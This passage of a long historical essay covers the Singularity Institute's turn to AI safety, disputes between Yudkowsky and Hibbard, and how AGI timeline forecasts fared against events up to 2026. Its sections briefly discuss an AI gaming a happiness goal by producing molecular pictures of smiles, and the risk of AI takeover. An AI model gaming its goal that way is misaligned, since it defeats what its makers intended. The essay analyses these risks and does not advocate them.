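Shane Legg, later of DeepMind, thought Yudkowsky's strategy was risky. He expected a team that worked on Friendliness without a concrete AI design to miss important things. He also expected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building a powerful AI, so a small group that insisted on solving it first would probably have no effect on the future. Yudkowsky replied that the two problems were not separate, because "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." He added that researchers had to stop thinking about their rivals and the time pressure before they could see what the problem required. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason not to leave safety until last, but it does not make the careful team more likely to finish in time.

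These recollections date from about six years later, and Yudkowsky warned that he was unsure of the order of events and even of the years. One reader remembered the change happening about a year earlier. Another quoted a message from 9 December 2002, in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, but that it would need at least $100 million a year and meanwhile "Moore's Law goes on ticking." He could have written that before or after he changed his mind. An exchange in May 2003 is clearer evidence.

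### Hibbard's criticism

Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, agreed that AI could be dangerous but expected the danger to come from its owners. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), he quoted the claims in *Creating Friendly AI* that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable" and that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who would also be the most likely to handle Friendliness well.

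Hibbard thought this put far too much trust in individuals. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers worth $5 billion, not on researchers' $5,000 machines. The corporations and governments that owned them would design them to pursue profit or political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement could force these owners to protect everyone's interests, through regulation and an agency that monitored AI development. He compared such regulation to existing rules on cars, household chemicals and pollution. He complained that the institute's guidelines left terms such as "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so that a wealthy organisation could interpret them as it liked.

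Yudkowsky replied that night. He wrote that few people wanted to destroy the world on purpose, and "The problem is people doing it by accident." People who did not know how to give an AI values would not get the ones they asked for, so those who fought over the choice were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". Someone who did know how could give it values that fairly represented humanity, and he expected such a person to want to. He also wrote that no guidelines of his could make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them. This is the argument of the 2008 essays, so Yudkowsky had adopted it by May 2003.

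Much of the disagreement came from different expectations about AI. Yudkowsky thought Hibbard was imagining many AIs that improved gradually at about the same rate, with designs that officials could inspect and understand. Yudkowsky was worried about a single AI that improved itself very rapidly. He conceded that the question might be one of ordinary politics if AIs could not improve themselves that fast.

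He also accepted part of the criticism. *Creating Friendly AI* was "confessedly incomplete", and he was alarmed that he had no full specification. A finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information the AI's senses receive, and computations it knows how to perform.

Yudkowsky's reply did not address the need to restrain careless projects. If most teams would destroy the world by accident, one cautious institute could not prevent it. He doubted that officials could recognise a safe design, but they might not have to, since a government can count and restrict large computers without understanding Friendliness. He had told Hibbard that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because people could use them to produce an AI by brute force without understanding it.

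The dispute continued for years. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky answered Hibbard's complaint about an example in which an AI meant to make people happy instead makes tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard wanted AIs to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and he thought an AI that did this better than humans would never be fooled by such pictures. But Yudkowsky was worried about what the AI would try to produce. An AI can recognise that a picture is not a happy person and still produce it if its goal rewards the picture.

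### The condition of 2004

In May 2004 Emerson announced the new policy in the institute's first bulletin. The institute would hold back from any project that might seriously threaten human survival "until it has been proven" that humanity as a whole would benefit. It is unclear how strict this was meant to be, because in the next sentence he said the institute would develop its theory of Friendliness until it was "complete enough" to begin, which could be much less than a proof. He also did not say who would check it.

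The institute still wanted to bring the Singularity closer, but safety was now a condition for starting. In the same bulletin, it explained that it worked on AI partly because AI was easier to accelerate than other routes to the Singularity.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) divided the problem of building a Friendly AI into three parts: keeping the AI's goals stable while it rewrote itself, choosing something good for it to do, and specifying the goal in a way that did not accidentally wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky considered the last the hardest. He thought it was much easier to build an AI that destroyed the world, because someone could try one design after another until something worked, without understanding why. He argued that faster computers made this trial and error easier but did not make Friendly AI any easier to build.

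In 2000 Yudkowsky needed faster hardware and feared that nanotechnology would be developed before AI. By 2004 he feared that improving hardware would help a careless AI project finish first. He still wanted to finish before anyone else, but now he had to do so ahead of careless AI projects, and his own task had become much harder.

Yudkowsky's new proposal also changed where an AI's morality would come from. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this should see that Fred really wants box B. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to do something similar for humanity by working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where those wishes agreed. In 1999 he had expected every superintelligence to reach the same truth whatever it started with. Under the new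 proposal, programmers had to make sure that the AI started from human minds.

### Did the institute slow down because its dates had failed?

In May 2004 none of the institute's main dates had passed, so missed deadlines cannot explain why it put safety first. Yudkowsky had preferred 2005, the likely year was 2008 and the target was 2010. The institute also did not say that building a mind was proving too hard, since Emerson presented the theory of Friendliness as the main unfinished part. He was appealing for money and recruits, so he had reason to sound optimistic, but his emphasis on Friendliness fits Yudkowsky's account.

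A shortage of money and staff is a more plausible explanation. By May 2004 the institute had given up Flare and still had too few donors and programmers. Yudkowsky had planned to start coding once he had the money, but it had not come, so the new condition did not stop any project that the institute could otherwise have started. Theory was also the only kind of work he could do alone on a very small budget.

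Yet the condition was not an obvious choice for an institute that needed money. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky wrote that AI researchers and the public were interested in projects with code, and that anyone who said "I'm not ready to write code" lost a great deal of status. The institute could have blamed the delay on a lack of funding and promised to start coding when donors paid for programmers.

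The Singularity Institute's behaviour once it had more money is better evidence of its motives. From 2006, Thiel's donations greatly increased its income, but by early 2011 it still had not started to build an AI. If money had been the only obstacle, it should have been hiring programmers by then. It also had trouble finding suitable people, so practical difficulties may have played a part. But the delay suggests that its change of view was genuine and that having little money had made it easier to act on.

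### The turn to mathematics

After 2004 the institute spent much of its effort on conferences and on attracting people through writing about rationality. In spring 2013, under its new name, MIRI, it relaunched itself as a mathematical research institute. Muehlhauser (2013) told supporters that this had been the goal "for roughly a decade", which would date the goal to about 2003. Mathematicians responded to this work much more quickly than academics had responded to the institute's philosophy and forecasting. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft of the first result within hours.

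The result concerned an AI that designs its own successor. Such an AI needs grounds for trusting the successor's reasoning, and the natural way to get them is to prove that whatever the successor proves will be true. But Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that a consistent formal system able to express ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An AI using such a system therefore cannot prove this about a successor that uses the same system. It could trust a successor with a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the last.

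Four people worked on the problem at a workshop in November 2012. One of them, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a way around a related theorem of Alfred Tarski's, which says that such a system cannot define truth for its own statements. Christiano's system would assign probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. According to Yudkowsky, the group then spent a week proving that successive versions could not work or would not help a self-modifying AI, until one looked as if it might.

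Muehlhauser said only that this "may lead to" a solution, and participants in a second workshop in April 2013 tried to find out whether it would. In 2004 Yudkowsky had called it "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint" to keep an AI's goals stable while it rewrote itself. The institute's first mathematical result came nine years later, and it was a possible way around one obstacle to doing this.

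## How did the forecasts turn out, and what do the misses show?

By December 2026 all the forecasts centred on 2005 to 2015 had failed, along with Yudkowsky's dates of 2020 and 2021. Vinge's window to 2030, Legg's 2028 and Kurzweil's 2029 were still open, and recent progress had made them look much more plausible. That progress came from large companies training AI with huge amounts of data and computing power, while Yudkowsky had expected a small team to write a seed AI by hand. Whether the misses show he was overconfident depends partly on how confident he claimed to be, which varied between forecasts.

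### The dates that have passed

Several of the forecast periods have passed. Good's range for human-level AI ended in 2003, Bukatin's in 2014 and the Singularity Institute's in 2020, and Voss had expected human-level AI by 2017 at the latest. Goertzel's hope of success by 2020 is harder to judge, because it depended on a concerted effort that nobody funded.

Nobody knows yet when the AI will arrive, so the table below measures how far off some of the forecasts were against two possible years. The first, 2028, is close to the shorter estimates of late 2026. The second, 2040, is Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil's median estimate for full automation, according to the podcast discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026).

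| Forecast | Date given | If AI arrives in 2028 | If AI arrives in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, 2001 | "Probably around 2008 or 2010" | 18 to 20 years too early | 30 to 32 years too early |
| Bukatin, about 1998 | 2010 to 2014 | 14 to 18 years too early | 26 to 30 years too early |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 (AI built without him) | 2020 | 8 years too early | 20 years too early |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | 2021 | 7 years too early | 19 years too early |
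| Legg, 2009 | 2028 | Correct | 12 years too early |
| Kurzweil, 2005 (human-level machines) | 2029 | 1 year too late | 11 years too early |
| LessWrong readers, 2009 (median) | 2067 | 39 years too late | 27 years too late |
| Bainbridge's contributors, 2005 (median) | 2085 | 57 years too late | 45 years too late |

These forecasters were not all predicting the same event, so gaps of a few years mean little, but larger gaps are more informative. Yudkowsky's forecast of 2020 is closer than either survey median whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2040. The institute's forecast of 2008 is much closer than the LessWrong readers' 2067 if AI arrives in 2028, but slightly further off if it arrives in 2040.

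Forecasts of early dates can also be proved wrong sooner. Yudkowsky had clearly missed his target by 2011, but a forecast of 2085 can't be proved wrong until AI arrives earlier or 2085 passes without it. A list of failed forecasts made today will therefore contain mostly early dates, even if some of the later dates turn out to be less accurate.

One forecast already looks too late. In the early 2020s the researcher Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power it would take to create a human-level AI, and arrived at dates centred on the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra correctly predicted the AI boom and that more computing power would drive progress, but the 2050s no longer seem plausible. Most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

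### How close are the open forecasts?

AI can now do some things that no person had managed. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in the weekly newsletter *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. In 2001 Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that turns the solar system into computers to solve this same problem.

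Other abilities lag behind. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, listed several unsolved problems: AI systems did not keep learning from new experience as people do, lost track of details in long conversations, and could still make basic mistakes in logic.

Legg's forecast has held up well. When he first made it, most people thought AGI was 50 to 100 years away, if it was possible at all, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024). In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, and thought it premature to say that anyone had achieved it, although executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently claimed this (CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, 2026).

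Legg now applies the date to "minimal" AGI, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would cover the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years later. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* (2025), he proposed a test for minimal AGI. The AI would have to pass a large set of ordinary human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to the system would spend months looking for a task it could not do.

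This makes his forecast easier to score than most, though an AI that met the standard late in 2028 might not finish the test until 2029. A miss would not show that his 50 per cent estimate was wrong, because a forecaster who gives even odds should expect to miss half the time.

If matching human intelligence means matching the best scientists and composers as well as ordinary people, Kurzweil's 2029 forecast was for something like Legg's full AGI, which is a harder test than minimal AGI. On Legg's schedule, minimal AGI in 2028 would lead to full AGI between 2031 and 2034. If Legg is right, Kurzweil's date could be a few years too early.

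Vinge's forecast window runs until the end of 2030. In his 2010 talk, he described beings that surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension", which AI has not yet done. He thought that computer hardware was on schedule and that the next few years of work on translation and self-driving cars would be "profoundly interesting". If AI did not achieve everything its optimists hoped for, he expected the remaining problems to be revelations in themselves. His window was 25 years wide and he attached no probability to it, so being right would be weaker evidence of skill than if he had named a single year.

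### Forecasts at the end of 2026

In November 2026 many forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that its AI's scores on well-specified tests were improving roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, and that most of the speedup came from the help of AI itself.

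The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, responded within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. A company with such an AI would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

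The group used several methods. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line, without assuming that AI would speed up research any further, gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its own research it had automated pointed to late 2027, and people's estimates of how much AI increased their output pointed to mid-2028. When the group ran its full model and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, those runs gave February 2027.

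The February date deserves the least weight. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had assigned a probability of under 4 per cent to a speed-up as large as the one METR's figures implied. The group was therefore relying on a small fraction of the model's runs. The methods are also less independent than they look, since several use data from Anthropic.

Most people outside Anthropic cannot check the main evidence, because the company redacted it to avoid helping competitors. Mother Jones reported that one sceptic wrote that METR's study "is missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. Cotra also wrote that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, far earlier than the 2050s.

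Mowshowitz thought the group had moved in the right direction but too far. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50 per cent. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

Erdil put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 per cent, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50 per cent. They disagreed mainly about whether better AI could keep producing still better AI on a roughly fixed supply of computers and data. In Patel's discussion, Erdil said there was too little evidence that this process would bring enormous gains before it stalled. He still expected AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store within the next year.

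Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that the forecasts relied too heavily on benchmarks. AI companies and evaluators often measure an AI by how long a person would need to do the tasks it can complete. Naam studied how OpenAI and Google used AI in their own work, where tasks are messier than in benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's benchmark implied. But Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, and METR had studied only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they studied.

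In June 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expected no AGI this decade and thought the field was not even close. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) pointed out that in January Hassabis had expected AGI in five to ten years, but by early summer was saying 2030, give or take a year. Marcus preferred the January forecast. He wrote before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and METR's study. By October Hassabis had moved his forecast again, to 2028 or 2029.

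Other dates moved just as quickly. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher later moved from about 2030 to 2027. By January 2001, Yudkowsky had moved his date further, from 2025 to 2008, mostly because of a design he had not yet built. The forecasters of 2026 were responding to AI that already existed and to measurements of its progress. That is a much better reason to change a date, though a forecast that moves by three years after one study could move back after another.

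### The wrong route

A forecaster can be right about when AI will arrive but wrong about how it will be developed. When Yudkowsky debated the subject with Hanson in 2008, he still imagined a small team finding some deep new insights and using them to write, in a basement, an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. He borrowed someone else's phrase for this, "a brain in a box in a basement".

AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel later used the debate as an example of overconfidence. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022), he wrote that Hanson had put more weight on computing power and "content" (roughly, data), and that both had since proved central to progress. Hanson did not foresee the method either. He had praised the hand-written Cyc, which Garfinkel considered a dead end.

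Yudkowsky expected a small program partly because the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel accepted that a fairly short program, perhaps ten million lines, might be enough to train a system with a person's abilities. But a short program can need enormous computing power to run, so the genome's size is no reason to think the work could be done in a basement.

Yudkowsky did better on another part of the debate. He had argued that a general AI design could handle many subjects without programmers adjusting it for each one. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), he admitted that even he had been surprised by how well such designs worked in AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and the language model GPT-3. He had meant his claims as lower limits on what general designs could do, and thought he had later forgotten this.

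Bukatin was right to look for software that writes software, but he expected it several years too early and by a different method. In 2010 he expected programmers to combine existing software into systems that could write programs. In May 2020, in *Futurist Thought and Singularity*, he dated the "deep learning revolution" roughly to a December 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition system. Deep learning trains large networks of simple units on many examples, so programmers do not have to write out the rules. He still thought progress on software that writes software was insufficient. In 2022 he added that GPT-3 had arrived only weeks after that remark and that AI could now write reasonably good programs from ordinary descriptions.

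Choosing the right resource to measure does not settle when human-level AI will arrive. Moravec and Cotra both treated computing power as the key, and it did turn out to be essential. Yet Moravec's 1988 forecast gave a date of 2010, and Cotra's gave a date about forty years after that. In his 2021 essay, Yudkowsky explained why this method is so unreliable. The date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about making minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first, and an error in either of the others could move the date by decades.

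The idea behind seed AI has held up better than the expectation that a small team would build it. AI is now helping to improve AI before it has surpassed its makers in everything, as Yudkowsky expected, but this is happening inside a large company with many researchers and enormous numbers of computers. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Erdil's doubt is close to Hanson's 1998 objection about diminishing returns.

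Vinge named several routes to superhuman intelligence, including AI and closer links between people and computers. His list left out so little that if superhuman intelligence arrives by 2030, he will probably be right about the route as well as the date. Yudkowsky took a greater risk by describing a particular design and team, and he was more clearly wrong.

### Do the misses show overconfidence?

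Garfinkel published his post in June 2022, after Yudkowsky had begun to say that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel put that risk at a low to middle single-digit percentage for this century. He worried that people were adopting Yudkowsky's estimate out of respect for him, and argued that they should give it no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

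Garfinkel thought the clearest evidence came from Yudkowsky's early years. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". The Singularity Institute then expected an AI by about 2008 or 2010, and made large claims for Flare, a programming language it later abandoned. Garfinkel considered the nanotechnology forecast especially relevant because it resembled Yudkowsky's later view of AI. In both cases, Yudkowsky was far more certain than most people that a new technology would soon bring disaster.

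Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that this was like criticising someone for an old school essay. Yudkowsky had been about twenty, had written that the AI date was "only a guess" and depended heavily on funding, and had since publicly disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. Habryka did not think AI by 2020 was an absurd forecast to make in 2000. He thought it might have come true if chips had improved faster and more talented people had worked in the field. He read the institute's range of 2005 to 2020 as roughly a 70 per cent interval rather than a 90 per cent one, meaning that such a range should contain the right answer 70 per cent of the time.

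That difference affects how strongly the miss suggests overconfidence. A sound forecaster's 90 per cent intervals miss 10 per cent of the time, and their 70 per cent intervals miss 30 per cent. Suppose an overconfident forecaster misses half the time with either kind, and a reader starts out thinking that Yudkowsky is equally likely to be sound or overconfident. After one miss with a 90 per cent interval, the probability that he is overconfident rises to about 83 per cent, because an overconfident forecaster is five times as likely to miss (50 per cent against 10). After one miss with a 70 per cent interval, the ratio is only five to three, and the probability rises to about 63 per cent. The institute did not state a confidence level, so its miss is weak evidence.

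Garfinkel's examples are also weaker evidence because of how he chose them. He called them cherry-picked and said that a fuller list would make Yudkowsky look better. Even a well-calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent 90 per cent intervals has about a 65 per cent chance of missing at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Someone looking for a miss will therefore usually find one, and needs to know how many forecasts succeeded before drawing a conclusion.

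Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast supports Garfinkel's argument better than the guess of 2010 that Garfinkel quoted. Yudkowsky stated a confidence level for it, so Habryka's point about guesses does not apply. *The Plan to Singularity* gave a 95 per cent chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, if progress continued at its current rate. A sound forecaster's 95 per cent intervals would miss only one time in twenty. On the same assumptions as before, there is about a 91 per cent chance that Yudkowsky was overconfident, ten times the chance that he was sound, though this is evidence only about his forecasting at age twenty.

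Yudkowsky had discussed his early forecasts six months before Garfinkel's post, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which is mostly an imaginary conversation. In it, Muehlhauser suggests that Yudkowsky acknowledge the predictions of "a certain teenaged futurist". Yudkowsky quotes his own 1999 forecast, which put seed AI in 2020 and a nanotechnological war before 2015. When another character objects that the forecast included no probabilities, Yudkowsky answers that in 1999 "almost nobody is putting probability distributions on things". But he had done so himself for nanotechnology, in the plan he published on 1 January 2000.

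Yudkowsky gave a better defence in the same passage, arguing that he could plainly see his error, whereas a more cautious forecaster might have put a very wide range around the same badly chosen date and never noticed the mistake. He also disliked it when people who had been wrong argued that nobody else could do better. The passage shows that he had publicly admitted the misses, which Garfinkel had not known him to do. Yudkowsky did not explain whether the nanotechnology forecast should make him less certain about the danger from AI, and left a fuller discussion for another time.

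We can't tell from his later forecasts whether the habit lasted. He has called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", so he has given few dates that anyone could check. His prediction that AI will kill everyone has not yet come true or failed.

After a long discussion, Garfinkel wrote that he should have either defended his claim about deference properly or dropped it, and that he had picked the first examples that came to mind. He thought he might remove one of them, about a technical argument for AI risk. But he rejected Habryka's comparison with a school essay, because very few people of that age decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade, start an organisation to prevent it and spend years working there. Garfinkel found this both impressive and worrying. He added that people may reach an idea early because they are too confident,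 and that being first does not make their later predictions reliable.

In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but called a mixed record "the price of entry" for original work. People who avoid bold claims don't make such visible mistakes. Ngo suggested discounting Yudkowsky's confidence but still taking his general view of AI seriously, because choosing the right ideas mattered more than putting exact odds on them.

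Another researcher, Rohin Shah, thought the odds mattered a great deal to anyone deciding how to spend money. If AI has a 99.99 per cent chance of killing everyone, work to prevent a pandemic from doing so can matter in only one case in 10,000, but it keeps more than half its value if the chance is below 50 per cent. Ngo replied that Shah was using one of Yudkowsky's estimates without the others. Yudkowsky also thought that most work on AI safety had little chance of success, so someone who accepted his whole view would not necessarily move money from pandemics to AI.

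## Is it reasonable to plan for an early date one thinks unlikely?

It can be, when preparing would help a great deal if the date is right and waste little if it is wrong. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect. Yudkowsky said in 2000 that his target of 2010 was not the most likely date, so missing it does not by itself show that he planned badly. The weaknesses in his planning were that he never estimated how much difference his project would make and did not count the harm that a finished AI might do.

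### The decision rule in the 2000 plan

In an appendix to *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky described a method for choosing between possible futures, which he called "navigation". A planner lists the futures, decides how good or bad each would be, and estimates how likely each would be under every available action. For each action, the planner multiplies each future's probability by its value and adds up the results. The best action has the highest total, which economists call its expected value.

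In Yudkowsky's example, action A has a 30 per cent chance of leading to a nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of leading to a Singularity. Action B reduces these chances to 20 and 45 per cent. He did not work out which action was better. If a Singularity has a value of S, a war has a value of −N, and a future with neither has a value of zero, then the expected value of action A is 0.50S − 0.30N and that of action B is 0.45S − 0.20N. A is better only if 0.05S is greater than 0.10N, so a Singularity has to be more than twice as good as a war is bad.

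The calculation leaves out what happens later in the futures with neither event, which make up 20 per cent under A and 35 per cent under B. Yudkowsky did not think such a future could last, and expected people either to blow themselves up or to invent better minds. Suppose half of these futures eventually lead to a Singularity and half to a war. Action A then gives a 60 per cent chance of a Singularity and action B gives 62.5 per cent, so B is better however much anyone values a Singularity. B gives the higher chance of a Singularity whenever more than a third of these futures lead to one.

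Yudkowsky said he had never actually done such sums. He thought it was enough to get the relative sizes right to within a factor of ten, and that if small changes in the assumptions changed the answer, the planner should use some other method. By that standard, his own example is too close for the calculation to settle. He did take two working rules from the mathematics. An action should be judged by how far it shifts the probabilities, and a shift matters more when the futures differ more in value. He used this to argue that even people who preferred uploading to AI should not sabotage AI projects, because the fighting would make both less likely and a war more likely.

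The same reasoning can justify an unlikely target. A project that reduced the danger of a nanotechnological war could be worth starting even if it would probably finish too late. But that depends on the size of the reduction, which he didn't estimate. If the project had one chance in a hundred of finishing by 2010, it could have reduced the risk it was meant to address by at most one hundredth. A slower project with a much better chance of finishing by 2020 might have reduced the risk more.

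Yudkowsky also treated all Singularities as successes, writing that people could not "afford to be picky" about which kind they got. Suppose that one AI in five kills everyone, and that this is as bad as a war. Action A then gives a 40 per cent chance of a good outcome and a 40 per cent chance of a disaster, while B gives 36 and 29 per cent. A is worth choosing only if a good outcome is at least 2.75 times as good as a disaster is bad. After he changed his mind about AI, Yudkowsky could therefore have kept the same rule and reached a much more cautious plan.

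### Arguments for and against preparing early

People who study this question today separate the probability of a date from how much they could achieve if it proved right. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the second quantity "leverage". Leverage can be higher at early dates for two main reasons. Few people are working on the problem yet, so each has more effect, and the danger is probably greater because fast progress gives governments and companies less time to notice and correct mistakes.

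Someone who prepares for an early date can change plans if the date passes, but someone who prepares only for a late one will have no chance to adjust if AI comes early.

However, resources grow over time, and a person who drops everything to prepare for the early date gives up some of that growth. The effective altruism movement, which pays for much work on AI risk, has historically grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year, according to Forethought. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large after the eight years from 2027 to 2035. In that time, researchers can also train others and discover which work is worth doing.

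In a note, Forethought compared what people could achieve if AI research became fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Using two sets of estimates, it valued a future without an AI takeover about 30 to 50 per cent more highly in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because very rapid progress could let a few people seize power. On those figures, cutting the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought suggests that experienced researchers who can start at once may well achieve that larger cut and should concentrate on early dates. It suggests that funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two.

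These figures are guesses, and the people who made them thought they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. The advice about who should prepare for which date is more useful, because it follows from how long different kinds of work take.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguished hedging against an early date from betting on it. A town near a volcano with a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year should prepare for an eruption but not cancel everything it had planned for the year after. Ord thought governments and universities did too little to prepare for early AI, while people already working on AI risk might be going beyond hedging and neglecting projects that take five years or more.

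He used his own work as an example. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and he put the chance of AI transforming the world within five years at about one in five. The risk of being too late therefore reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth. When he began *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, he worried that transformative AI might arrive before the book could have much influence. It did not, and readers who now work on those threats tell him the book inspired them.

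Ord also warned that people may stop listening to a group when a year it has named passes without incident. The Singularity Institute's dates had this effect on Garfinkel, who cited them in 2022 as evidence against Yudkowsky's later warnings. A planner can avoid some of this damage by keeping targets separate from forecasts. Yudkowsky did this in the plan, but the institute did not a year later.

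### How the better choice can flip

An example with invented numbers shows how these arguments combine. A team wants to reduce the risk of an AI disaster. It can start work now with the few people it has, or spend five years training more people. If AI comes within five years, starting now reduces the risk by three percentage points and training does not reduce it. If AI comes later, starting now reduces the risk by one point and training reduces it by two.

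| Chance that AI comes within five years | Average reduction from starting now | Average reduction from training | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 points | 1.8 points | Training |
| 25% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points | Equal |
| 40% | 1.8 points | 1.2 points | Starting now |

A team that gives an early date a 40 per cent chance should still start now, although it thinks a late date is more likely. If it gives an early date only a 10 per cent chance, it should train people, even though AI might arrive before the training ends.

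The balance point depends on how much harm hurrying does. If hurrying would leave the team too exhausted to achieve anything if AI comes late, the probability of the early date has to reach 40 per cent before hurrying is worthwhile. If nobody is exhausted but rushed work adds one point of risk whenever AI arrives, the balance point rises to 50 per cent, so it is no longer reasonable for the team to hurry for a date it thinks unlikely.

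### The choices of the early 2000s

Yudkowsky tried to limit the harm from a missed date and to make an early start useful even then. He wrote that he had planned the project so that setbacks would delay it rather than end it, and so that the early stages would be useful even if the later ones failed. If money was short, the institute could start with about $30,000 and go back to part-time work if no more came. He also rejected plans that relied on exhausting people.

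This worked less well than he had hoped, because the institute cancelled Flare, the stage most likely to be useful on its own. Most of the work that proved useful after 2008 was slower, such as the writing that attracted researchers. The institute could have begun more of that work in 2000 if it had expected to need people in 2012.

The early date also affected whom the institute looked for. A project planned to last twenty years would have had more reason to keep in touch with promising students than to frighten off all but the best programmers. By 2012 the institute was recruiting high-school students, work that Forethought lists as much less valuable if AI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035 or later.

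Hardly anyone was trying to make superhuman AI safe in 2000, so the argument that few people were working on the problem was as strong as it has ever been. But an early worker has more effect only if there is something useful to do. Nobody then had an advanced AI to study, and the institute did not announce its first mathematical result until 2013. In the example, starting at once might have brought a benefit of a tenth of a point instead of three points.

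Webmind is a clearer case of bad planning. Accepting all the money on offer in 1999 would have meant giving investors a larger share of the company. That would have been a modest loss for the founders if revenue came as soon as they expected. If it did not, having too little money could close the company, as happened in 2001. The founders could have seen at the time that running out of money would be worse than giving up a larger share, even without knowing that the boom would end.

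### Study and savings under short timelines

Some people have recently made larger personal changes than most of the Singularity Institute's supporters did. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) described Joshua Clymer, a mathematics and computer science student who had taken a gap year from Columbia University to work at the Center for AI Safety. He did not expect to go back, because he thought AI would very probably replace most jobs within two decades and did not want to spend two more years on a diploma. A colleague had left Stanford for similar reasons.

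Twenty years is long enough to finish a degree and use it, so that forecast alone is a weak reason to leave university. Clymer's better reason was that he could help prevent a catastrophe now, while few people were doing so. He also risked less by starting with a gap year, since a student can usually return from one.

In late November 2026 Business Insider asked six AI safety researchers about their finances. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* summarised their answers, which varied far more than their worries about AI.

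| Researcher | Estimate of the danger | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century unless humanity changes course | Continues |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Continues |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% chance of extinction within a decade | Stopped |
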